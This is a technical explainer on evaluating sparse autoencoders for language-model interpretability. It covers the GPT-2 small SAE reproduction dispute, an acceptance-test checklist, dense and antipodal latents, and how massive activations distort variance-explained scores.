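Researchers often run models in 16-bit formats to save memory. One of these, bfloat16, keeps only about two to three significant digits. Between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers, so 200.4 becomes 200. Such errors can push a latent across its threshold if it was already close, but they should not stop a strongly firing latent from firing. SAELens' maintainers have found that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, though they don't know why, so precision is a more likely cause of problems in an SAE trained in that format.

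The other common format, float16, can't represent numbers above 65,504. A larger activation becomes infinite, and the encoder's sums may then contain infinity minus infinity, which the computer records as "not a number". A test for whether such an entry is above zero returns false, so the harness counts every affected latent as inactive and reports zero with no sign of an error. Rerunning a few thousand tokens in 32-bit precision and counting the invalid entries checks for both problems.

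### The dispute over the GPT-2 small SAEs

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each had about 25,000 latents, and Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The unmodified model had a prediction loss of about 3.3. When any one SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations, the loss stayed below 3.6.

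Sam Marks, another researcher, then tested two of the SAEs with different code. These are Bloom's published figures alongside Marks's first attempt and a second attempt on OpenWebText:

| Layer | Measured by | L0 | Latents that fired | Variance explained | Loss with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bloom | 14.7 | 83% | 98% | 3.33 |
| 1 | Marks, first attempt | 17.5 | 54% | 92% | 5.95 |
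| 1 | Marks, OpenWebText | 15 | 46% | 95% | 6.45 |
| 7 | Bloom | 57.3 | 100% | 93% | 3.45 |
| 7 | Marks, first attempt | 65.4 | 95% | 82% | 4.29 |
| 7 | Marks, OpenWebText | 59.2 | 96% | 86% | 4.38 |

Marks thought he and Bloom were equally likely to have a bug. The first possible cause was padding, since counting padding tokens would have made the published loss look better than it was. Bloom replied that the data contained little padding, recalculated the loss on more text, and again found it low. Bloom also generated text with an SAE in place, and GPT-2 wrote about as well as it did without one.

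Bloom now put the chance of a simple bug at 80% and thought the wrong activations were the most likely cause. The SAEs took the vector before each block as input, so "layer 1" meant the output of the first block. Marks might have used the output of the second. But Marks had already compared the activations from two libraries and found them identical. The close match in L0 also suggested that both researchers were using the same activations.

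The next possible cause was the dataset, since Marks hadn't used OpenWebText at first. After he switched to it, L0 at layer 1 almost exactly matched Bloom's, but the loss there rose from 5.95 to 6.45.

Some of the smaller disagreements had simple causes. Marks had counted a latent as alive only if it fired within a sample of 8,192 tokens, and Bloom pointed out that this was far too few. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not firing in a sample that size. Marks noticed that Bloom had calculated the variance without first subtracting the average activation, which makes an SAE look better. In the toy example, this mistake would raise the variance explained from 95% to 98%. Bloom corrected it and got nearly the same figures, so the mistake didn't explain the gap.

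Bloom then loaded one of Marks's SAEs and got a high L0 and a large reconstruction error. Bloom's code subtracted the decoder bias before encoding, and Marks's code appeared not to. When Bloom added the bias back to cancel the subtraction, the results became reasonable. However, Marks's code did subtract the bias, in a part that was hard to read. Marks had also checked that Bloom's SAEs gave the same outputs in both codebases, and found that shifting the inputs by the bias made the results worse. Bloom then tried the correction on all of Marks's residual-stream SAEs. It helped only some of them, and Bloom withdrew the explanation that the two codebases treated the bias differently.

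Logan Riggs, a third researcher, found the cause. Riggs loaded Bloom's SAEs and got good results up to 128 tokens into a text and much worse ones after that. Bloom had trained and tested on texts of 128 tokens, while Marks had tested on texts of any length. Marks reproduced Bloom's results after limiting the texts to 128 tokens.

### Why position 129 was different

Anders and Bloom (2024) followed this up in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* by running 100,000 tokens through GPT-2 small in texts of 1,024 tokens. L0, reconstruction error and the rise in prediction loss were all normal up to position 128 and then increased sharply. Layers 1 to 4 were the worst affected, while the SAEs for some later layers still worked fairly well up to about position 200. In a text of 1,024 tokens, 87.5% of the positions come after the 128th, so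 searching long documents with these SAEs produces most of the hits and misses at positions where the SAEs are unreliable.

The late activations had, if anything, slightly smaller norms than the early ones. Plotting each token's L0 against its position therefore reveals this fault, but plotting L0 against norm, which exposes outliers such as the first token, wouldn't.

The fault may depend on how the model encodes position. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, and an SAE trained on 128-token texts isn't trained on the vectors for later positions. Marks's SAEs were for Pythia 70M, which encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention blocks, and they still worked beyond 128 tokens. But Marks had also trained them on texts of varying length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In the comments on the follow-up, Anders thought position vectors probably explained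 most of the error at layer 0 but doubted that they did at later layers, where they make up a small part of the activation. Exceeding the stored context size is therefore a reason to test an SAE, but it doesn't prove that the SAE has failed.

If L0 rises sharply after position 128, Marks's average L0 at layer 1 should have been far above 15. Perhaps Marks's code measured L0 and prediction loss on different batches, and only the loss batch contained long texts. A matching L0 supports the other results only if it was measured on the same tokens.

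### Tests from the dispute

Marks proposed a test that any harness with a splice-loss calculation should pass. The harness captures the true activations and puts them back unchanged where the reconstructions would go. The loss should equal the ordinary loss, about 3.3 in this case. If it doesn't, the fault is in the code that replaces activations or calculates the loss, because the test doesn't use the SAE. SAELens has an option that does nearly the same thing by adding the reconstruction error back to the reconstruction, which restores the original activation.

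This identity patch also passes if the replacement code never runs. Replacing the activations with zeros covers that case, since the loss should then become much worse. Neither version can detect a wrong layer or a wrong scale, because the true activations are harmless wherever the harness puts them back, and Marks's code would probably have passed.

Marks also suggested that Bloom run Marks's SAEs through Bloom's code. Testing both SAEs in both codebases helps locate the fault. If both SAEs fail in only one codebase, the fault is probably in that codebase. If one SAE fails in both, the fault is more likely in the SAE or its files. If each SAE works only in its owner's code, the two codebases probably follow different conventions, for example about the bias.

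Someone working alone can do the equivalent by running an SAE with well-established figures through the harness. This SAE should be for the same model as the one being checked and be tested on the same texts. Marks's Pythia SAEs worked on long texts, so testing Marks's code with them would not have revealed that it was producing misleading figures for GPT-2.

Reproducing a single recorded activation is a stricter check than matching an average such as L0, which can come out right by accident much more easily. Neuronpedia's catalogue shows how strongly a latent fires on each token of its example texts. A harness that gives the same value on the same token, with the same preceding text, almost certainly has the right layer, scale and bias.

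### An acceptance test

The first steps are the most specific and take the least effort. For steps 2 to 7, the harness should run in 32-bit precision on text like the training data, in passages no longer than the stored context size. A few thousand tokens are enough, except for judging which latents are dead.

| Step | A pass rules out | A failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Print the stored settings and the first few tokens of a prompt | Wrong model; missing or doubled start token | An input error to correct before going on |
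| 2. Capture the same activations with a second library | Altered weights; confusion between the libraries' hook names | Default processing, if the model's loss is normal; otherwise a neighbouring capture point |
| 3. Encode a text alone, then in two batches: one with texts of equal length, one with longer texts | Unmasked padding; BatchTopK in training mode | Padding, if only the second batch changes the code; the batch rule, if both do |
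| 4. Put back the true activations, then zeros | Errors in the replacement and loss code | Replacement code that never runs, if zeros have no effect; reading and writing at different places, if the true activations change the loss |
| 5. Compare L0, FVU and one recorded activation with the published values | Most errors of layer, scale and bias | A wrong setting; change one at a time and confirm the correction on several SAEs |
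| 6. Compare the splice loss with the published value, on the tokens from step 5 | Faults that leave L0 intact | Different texts or a different formula, if step 5 passed |
| 7. If step 5 or 6 fails, run a known-good SAE for the same model | Faults in the shared code, so suspicion moves to the first SAE's files or settings | A fault in the harness itself |
| 8. Plot L0 and FVU by position on the texts of the actual study, at the study's precision | Problems with text length, text type or rounding | Texts unlike the training data, or low precision if a 32-bit run removes the problem |

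Steps 5 and 6 assume that the publisher calculated the figures correctly and on comparable text. Bloom's variance figures had a small error, and the published losses held only for texts of up to 128 tokens. If every earlier step passes and the results differ only from the published values, it is reasonable to ask the publisher for the evaluation code before changing the harness.

If step 8 fails only at late positions, the simplest fix is to split the texts into passages of the training length, each with its own start token if training used one. The model then processes each passage without the text before it, so a concept that depends on something several paragraphs back may really be absent from the activations. An SAE trained on longer texts is better for such concepts.

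## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

A harness can pass every step of this test even when a few dense latents in an otherwise sparse code fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, and fewer than 0.06% of the latents in any of them (fewer than 80) were dense. If each of these fired on 20% of tokens, they would make up about 16 of the active latents on an average token, in SAEs with an L0 below 100.

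Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are training artefacts or reflect something the model does. The answer matters when counting hits, because a dense latent fires often on almost any text.

### Why dense latents look like artefacts

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest always tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more as the text went on, and the other was active on about 35% and fired more near the start. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responded to repetition. But the ten densest latents often included two with almost exactly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense of the two seemed to have no meaning. Gao and colleagues conjectured that such pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure", with one latent cancelling the other's spurious activations.

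*Jumping Ahead* found more dense latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, which use separate computations to decide whether a latent fires and how strongly. It also cited a 2024 finding by Cunningham and Conerly that dense latents tend to be harder to interpret. Its human raters judged the three designs about equally interpretable, but they rated only 405 latents. If at most 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 405 contains at most 0.24 dense latents on average, so the raters probably saw none.

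In research notes from Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the usual way of scoring an SAE hides dense latents. A language model uses each latent's description to predict how strongly the latent fires on unlabelled texts. Researchers then average the accuracy of these predictions over latents, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens counts no more than one that fires on one in a million. An SAE could score very well if most of its latents each detected one specific pair of adjacent tokens, even with a few uninterpretable latents doing all the reconstruction.

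Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average in which each latent's score s is weighted by its density p:

weighted score = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Densities sum to L0, the average number of latents active per token, so weighting each latent's score by its density gives the average score over all the activations in a sample of text. For example, a dictionary might have 10,000 latents, of which ten score 0.1 and fire on 50% of tokens, while the rest score 0.8 and fire on 0.1%. The plain average is 0.80, but the weighted average is 0.57 because the ten dense latents account for a third of all activations.

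The notes also explain why training allows dense latents. Penalising L0 means penalising the average density, so two latents that each fire on 20% of tokens cost the same as one that fires on 39% and one that fires on 1%. If a dense latent reduces the reconstruction error, the penalty does little to discourage it. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density, which makes a latent's cost proportional to

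p + p²/p₀

where p₀ is the density at which the two terms are equal. With p₀ at 10%, the cost of a latent that fires on 1% of tokens rises by a tenth, while the cost of one that fires on 50% becomes six times as high. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this removed most dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse at the same L0. The frequency-weighted score tended to improve, while the plain average showed no clear pattern.

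In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added a strong penalty on dense latents when they trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. No latent fired on more than 10% of tokens in the residual-stream SAEs they measured. If one of these latents does so in a user's harness, the most likely causes are a fault in the harness or text unlike the training data.

### Retraining without the dense directions

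If training produced dense latents whatever the activations contained, a new SAE would have them even after someone removed the directions that the old ones used. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text, found its dense latents, and removed from every activation the part that lies in the subspace those latents span:

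x′ = x − Px

Here P projects a vector onto the subspace. In the toy example from the first section, latent 4 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Token A, (3, 4, 2), has a component of 5 along this direction, so removing that component subtracts (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 2).

They then trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents from the original activations and trained another SAE. With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had almost no dense latents, while the control still had many.

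The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps and did not change with longer training. Dense latents are therefore not a sign of unfinished training, but they could still result from a flaw in the training objective, which would also persist.

### Opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues also found that most of the densest latents come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents that point in opposite directions. They gave each latent an antipodality score:

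sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The vectors e and d are a latent's encoder row and decoder direction, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy SAE, latents 3 and 5 have opposite encoder rows and opposite decoder directions, so each scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Latents 1 and 2 also have opposite encoder rows, but their decoder directions are at right angles, so the product is zero. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found none.

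Most latents with a density above 30% scored more than 0.9. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop forerunner of the paper, the two latents in a pair never fire together.

Pairs arise because latents in these SAEs can't have negative activations, so a signal that varies in both directions needs two. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived the optimal dictionary for a one-dimensional signal. When the sparsity penalty is small, the decoder bias sits at the signal's median. If more than half the tokens share the lowest value, that value is the median, and one latent covers everything above it. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs two opposite latents. Neither can then fire on more than half the tokens,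 which fits the usual range of 10% to 50%.

Dorrell's proof assumes a penalty on the size of activations, which TopK and JumpReLU SAEs don't use. It still makes Gao and colleagues' conjecture unlikely for most pairs, since a perfectly optimised dictionary would contain these pairs. The result depends only on how the signal's values are distributed, so finding a pair doesn't show that the signal is meaningful.

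### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues examined the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B to find out what dense latents represent. They used automatic tests to sort dense latents into six classes.

| Class | What it tracks | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Start of text: all layers; the others: mostly before layer 10 |
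| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate confidence | Over 20% of the encoder weight in ten such directions | Mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses start with the same character | Dense only at the last layer |
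| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | The word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where chance is 0.5 | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Typically one pair in a layer |

The alphabet class shows how arbitrary the 10% cutoff can be. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the test, but only 21 of them were dense. A latent that promotes tokens starting with "R" fires on 16% of tokens, while one that promotes tokens starting with "br" fires on 0.6%. The two seem to have the same kind of function at different levels of detail.

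The evidence for the nullspace class is the most mechanical. A model's last step, the unembedding, multiplies the final activation by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. Some directions hardly affect these scores even though activations have large components along them. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured how much of each latent's encoder row lay in them. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than 20% of their weight there. Three-quarters of these were dense, and those dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE.

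Such a direction can still change the predictions indirectly, because the model rescales the activation according to its length before the unembedding. A longer vector shrinks more, so a large component in an otherwise inert direction reduces all the scores, which makes the model less confident without changing which token is most likely. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, for example, the likelier one has a probability of 88%. If the extra length halves both scores, that probability falls to 73%.

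To test this, Sun and colleagues held the activation constant along each latent's direction and measured the change in entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain. They did the same for 50 random latents. Some nullspace latents affected entropy far more than the random ones, especially latent 14325. When they also froze the rescaling, latent 14325's effect became much smaller, as the explanation predicts. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and what they do is still unclear.

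Context-binding latents respond to different content in different texts. At layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 form a pair and fire on alternating stretches of a text. In one text, 7541 fired on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue texts normally, then again while pushing its activations towards one or the other of a pair of latents. A second language model judged which latent's passages, taken from the same text, each continuation resembled. If the direction of the push made no difference, roughly half of the changes in verdict should go the intended way. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% did. For latents 7541 and 2009, the judge found 4% of cases unclear, but 71% when the comparison passages came from other texts. The other ten reported pairs showed similar increases.

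These directions therefore affect what the model writes about, but they may represent whichever idea is active in the current text. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out a single abstract meaning across texts. In either case, a description based on examples from one text will be too specific. Given one set of examples, the labelling model described latent 7541 as representing the rock band Greta Van Fleet.

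### Whether removal shows meaning

The retraining experiment shows that training does not create dense latents from just any activations. This model's activations contain a dense signal, although the model may not use it.

Suppose that 50 unrelated features each occur on 1% of tokens and that their directions share a small component. At least one of the features occurs on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of tokens, so a latent that points along the shared component could be dense. Removing that direction would eliminate the latent from a retrained SAE, as in the experiment, even though the model has 50 sparse features and no dense one. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind.

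Their control matched the number of latents removed, but the dense latents probably accounted for much more of the variance than the control latents did. Removing non-dense directions with the same total variance would have been a fairer comparison.

The case that dense latents are meaningful therefore depends on the taxonomy, especially on steering and ablation, and Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of these latents. Chen and Batson provide some independent support in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). They examined the ten densest units in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks, and found plausible interpretations for six, including units for commas and newlines. The transcoder had 30 million units, enough to split a dense signal into many sparse ones, so they were surprised to find interpretable dense units.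 They found no opposite pairs, but there was no strong reason to expect any, because a transcoder reconstructs a computation rather than a set of activations.

The individual latents in a dense subspace may not be meaningful, even when the subspace is. The workshop paper found that SAEs trained from different random starting weights learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Because dense latents are often active together, mixtures of the true directions can reconstruct the activations about as well as the true directions themselves. A latent might then respond partly to position and partly to confidence, and look like noise in its examples.

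### How to check one dense latent

Researchers should measure the latent's density on ordinary text, without special tokens, and compare it with the figure from Neuronpedia or the publisher. If the latent fires on 30% of tokens in their harness but the published figure is 0.5%, the problem is more likely to be the harness or the text than the latent. The sample should include many separate texts, because a context-binding latent can stay active for a whole passage.

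If a dense latent's antipodality score is close to 1 and its partner points the opposite way, it is better to treat the two as one signal by subtracting the partner's activation from the latent's. The difference can be positive or negative, and any meaning is more likely to show up in it than in either activation alone. Sun and colleagues found that the combined activation of latents 14325 and 13748 tracked the model's entropy closely.

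Correlating a latent's signal with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop can show whether the latent tracks position. Sun and colleagues did this on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, using rank correlation, which requires only that the signal consistently rise or fall with distance. They used the activation's component along the decoder direction as the signal because the latent's activation is zero below its threshold. Newlines and full stops tend to occur together, so a latent may correlate with both. Adding artificial newlines can help separate the effects of layout and content. One paragraph-tracking latent did not respond to them, which suggests that it tracked real paragraph breaks.

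One check on a latent that fires on a large share of tokens is whether it recurs in an SAE trained on the same activations from a different random start. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the other dictionary. The baseline is the share of the whole dictionary that passes, which was 47% to 63% in the five models where they found the most important latents least reproducible. Latents that jointly rebuild the first principal component almost never pass.

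A latent that fails to recur needs a second test, because it may have changed direction within a subspace that does recur. If one run finds three directions at right angles and another finds a direction equally close to all three, its cosine with each is only 0.58, even though it lies entirely within their subspace. The second test projects the latent's direction onto the subspace spanned by the other SAE's dense latents. If the projection keeps most of its length, the signal has recurred and only the latent's direction within the subspace is arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern among unstable latents in general.

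A dense latent can be ablated by holding the activation constant along its direction on several thousand tokens and recording the changes in prediction loss and entropy. Ablating fifty random latents in the same way gives a first comparison, as in the nullspace experiment. But most random latents are sparse and point along directions with less variance, so a dense latent may have a larger effect because its ablation changes the activations more. Directions with similar variance make a better control. If the latent's effect is still unusually large, the model probably depends on that signal, even if nobody can yet say what it represents.

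If a latent has an opposite partner but fails the other tests, it is evidence only of a dense signal. A latent that tracks position and has a clear effect when ablated probably has a real function, although it is still a poor detector of a concept such as deception. A latent that has no partner, does not recur and has no effect when ablated is the most likely to be an artefact.

### What a penalty on dense latents may cost

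A density penalty changes the SAE but not the model's activations. If the activations contain a dense signal, the SAE must either spread it over less dense latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. A signal present on half of all tokens needs at least five latents if none may fire on more than 10%. Each latent might cover one range of positions or one group of topics. Their descriptions could look more precise than that of a single dense latent but match what the model represents less closely.

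Smith and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and a commenter on their notes objected that dense latents might be the basis of real dense subspaces. Smith and colleagues replied that something like this was quite plausible and that they had published the penalty as an idea rather than a proven improvement. Their frequency-weighted score can't resolve the question, because splitting one dense latent into several narrower ones could raise the score without bringing the dictionary closer to the model.

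The penalty can also cause a false zero result. A researcher who searches Gemma Scope 2 for a single latent that tracks position or confidence may find none because training discouraged latents of that density. The researcher can check by training one linear model to predict the quantity from the SAE's code and another to predict it from the reconstruction error. If the code predicts it well, the signal is spread over several latents. If only the error predicts it well, the SAE did not capture the signal.

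Another option is to allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can cover both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment. Dorrell notes that opposite pairs disappear in SAEs of this kind. The method avoids using two latents for one signal without forcing the signal to be rare. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* found that switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced reconstruction error by about 30% to 40% on artificial data but increased it on activations from a language model and a vision model.

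## Reconstruction scores that hide a bad dictionary

An SAE can match its published L0, run in a correct harness and have few dense latents, yet still miss much of what distinguishes one token from another. Publishers often cite the share of variance an SAE explains, which can exceed 99%, as evidence of its quality. In some models such a score means little, because a few enormous values account for nearly all the variance.

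### Three formulas with one name

Variance explained is 1 minus FVU, but researchers calculate FVU in at least three ways. With μ as the average activation, they are:

- Ratio of averages: Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²
- Average of ratios: the mean over tokens of ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖²
- Uncentred: Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖²

The toy example in the first section used the ratio of averages. Here are three tokens for which the formulas give different results. Their average is (4, 0).

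| Token | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from average | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 36 | 100 |
| Second | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Third | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 9 | 18 | 10 |

With the ratio of averages, the unexplained fraction of variance is 18/72, so the SAE explains 75%. With the average of ratios, the unexplained fraction is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, so it explains 67%. With the uncentred formula, the fraction is 18/120, so it explains 85%. Yet the SAE has completely lost the second coordinate, which is the only difference between the second and third tokens.

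For SAEs on the same layer, the average of ratios tends to be roughly proportional to the ratio of averages, so both usually rank the SAEs in the same order. The proportion differs between layers, and a single token very close to the average can make the average of ratios extremely large. Marks noticed the uncentred formula in Bloom's figures for GPT-2 small. It inflates the score most when the average activation has a large norm, and it is still in use. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) calls its uncentred figure "explained variance" by custom, but explains that it is the share of the activations' squared norm that the SAE recovers.

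The larger problem is that even with the right formula, one large activation can dominate the score. If the first activation is (100, 0) and the SAE again reconstructs it exactly, the scores rise to 99.7%, 99.5% and 99.8%, while the other two reconstructions are as bad as before.

### Massive activations

Language models regularly produce tokens with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a token's vector, often several orders of magnitude larger than normal. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the first position of a text. In each model, more than 98% of tokens produced massive activations there.

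The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward blocks amplify enormously. The vectors for full stops and newlines can move towards that direction in a similar way. The large values stay in the residual stream until blocks near the end of the model cancel them. In the blocks between, many attention heads attend to these tokens by default.

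Researchers are still studying the details of the mechanism. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the values appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of a feed-forward block's input switches them on, and argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

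The affected coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so these tokens all point in almost the same direction. Because variance depends on squared distances, if 1% of tokens are 100 times as far from the average as the rest, they contribute 99% of the variance. Most of the variance then lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). The same tokens activate thousands of latents in Gemma Scope.

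### Splitting the error along one direction

Delisle and Tan showed how much error a dominant PC1 can hide. Each error vector has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared error. The same holds for each activation's distance from the average. If w1 is the share of the variance along PC1, then

FVU = w1 × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w1) × (content FVU)

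where content FVU is the squared error outside PC1 divided by the variance outside PC1. In their SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is close to zero and

content FVU ≈ FVU × 1/(1 − w1)

In the three-token example, PC1 is the first coordinate and w1 is 54/72, or 0.75, so the factor is 4. An FVU of 0.25 therefore becomes a content FVU of 1, which means the SAE explains none of the remaining variance.

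Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of several language models and tested them on Wikipedia text. These are six of the results:

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Variance explained | Content FVU | Content FVU / FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 0.227 | 26 |
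| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 0.217 | 3.3 |

In Qwen, only 0.112% of the variance lies outside PC1. The SAE leaves 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, nearly all of it outside PC1, so it fails to explain about 33% of the variance there (0.037/0.112). Qwen's SAEs have the highest variance explained in the table but the worst content FVU.

Content FVU still gives more weight to directions with more variance, so a value of 0.33 doesn't mean that a third of the model's concepts are missing. The SAE also did better than a simple baseline that kept the 64 largest principal-component coefficients outside PC1 on each token, which left 47% of the content unexplained.

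### Why the most important latents did not recur

A dominant PC1 also distorts attempts to find a dictionary's most important latents. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model with different random seeds. They scored each latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and measuring the rise in the model's prediction loss. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The reverse would be expected, since the model and its data should determine important latents more strongly than others.

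TopK limits how many latents fire but does not penalise how strongly they fire. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (6, 0). One latent pointing along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with an activation of 6. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it with activations of 5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs would work equally well, so each training run can settle on a different set.

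If a researcher removes the second of these latents, the reconstruction becomes (3, 4), so the model receives a large value in a coordinate that was zero in the original activation. The prediction loss may rise sharply even if the model has no use for either latent's direction. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lay outside PC1, which left the reconstruction along PC1 unchanged. In GPT-2 this produced 97.5% of the full effect, so much of the measured importance comes from breaking the cancellation.

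They also added a small penalty on the sum of activations. In the example, that sum is 6 for the single latent and 10 for the pair, so the penalty favours the single latent. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and content FVU each changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs with this kind of penalty did not have the problem in any model.

The latents that rebuild PC1 can also crowd out others. On tokens with massive activations, they took up about 63 of the 64 places in the code. On ordinary tokens, they took up about three places in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen, which leaves 37 in Qwen for everything else, including faint concepts.

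### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The last step is necessary because the model predicts much worse without the component. When they replaced it with its average in Qwen, the prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44.

In the models where the top latents had recurred less often than the rest, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 now recurred. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen, from 0.330 to 0.218, but by less than 5% in the other models. The recurrence rate across the whole dictionary hardly changed in most models, so this does not fix the general instability of SAEs.

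For a dictionary that already exists, a researcher can exclude latents aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded those with a squared cosine similarity to PC1 of at least 0.01. These made up under 4% of live latents. They then tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. This never worked with the original ranking in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen, but it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively with the filtered ranking.

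The problem is much weaker in some settings. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is less dominant, about 90% of the top 50 recurred without any correction. At the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% recurred. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B because other tokens also have massive activations.

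The gap between content FVU and FVU also varies among public dictionaries. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU is typically only 2% to 5% higher than FVU, although it is 56% higher at one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, content FVU is typically about twice FVU.

Tokens with extreme activation norms can distort the score in either direction. The Qwen team excluded such activations when training its public SAEs, Qwen Scope. When Delisle and Tan tested one of the layer-7 SAEs on all tokens, its FVU was 1.02, worse than always predicting the average. Without the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms, it was 0.24. At layer 18, removing such tokens raised the FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. A user who doesn't filter them out might discard a decent dictionary at one layer and overrate another.

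### Latents that respond to a token's length

In Pythia 1.4B, a token's position along PC1 is almost perfectly correlated with its norm. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that ordinary SAEs give norm too much influence over which latents fire. A latent's value depends on

e·x = ‖e‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(e, x)

so a long activation can beat a shorter one that points more closely along the latent's encoder row. But most modern language models divide each vector by its length before an attention or feed-forward block reads it. Swapping the directions of two tokens' activations disturbed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their norms.

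Their cosine-scored SAE replaces this product with

s × ‖x‖ᵃ × cos(e, x)

where training chooses the scale s and the exponent a, and x is measured from the decoder bias. An exponent of 1 gives the usual dependence on norm, and 0 removes it. On layer 18 of Qwen3 8B, a single shared exponent settled at about 0.26. When each latent had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

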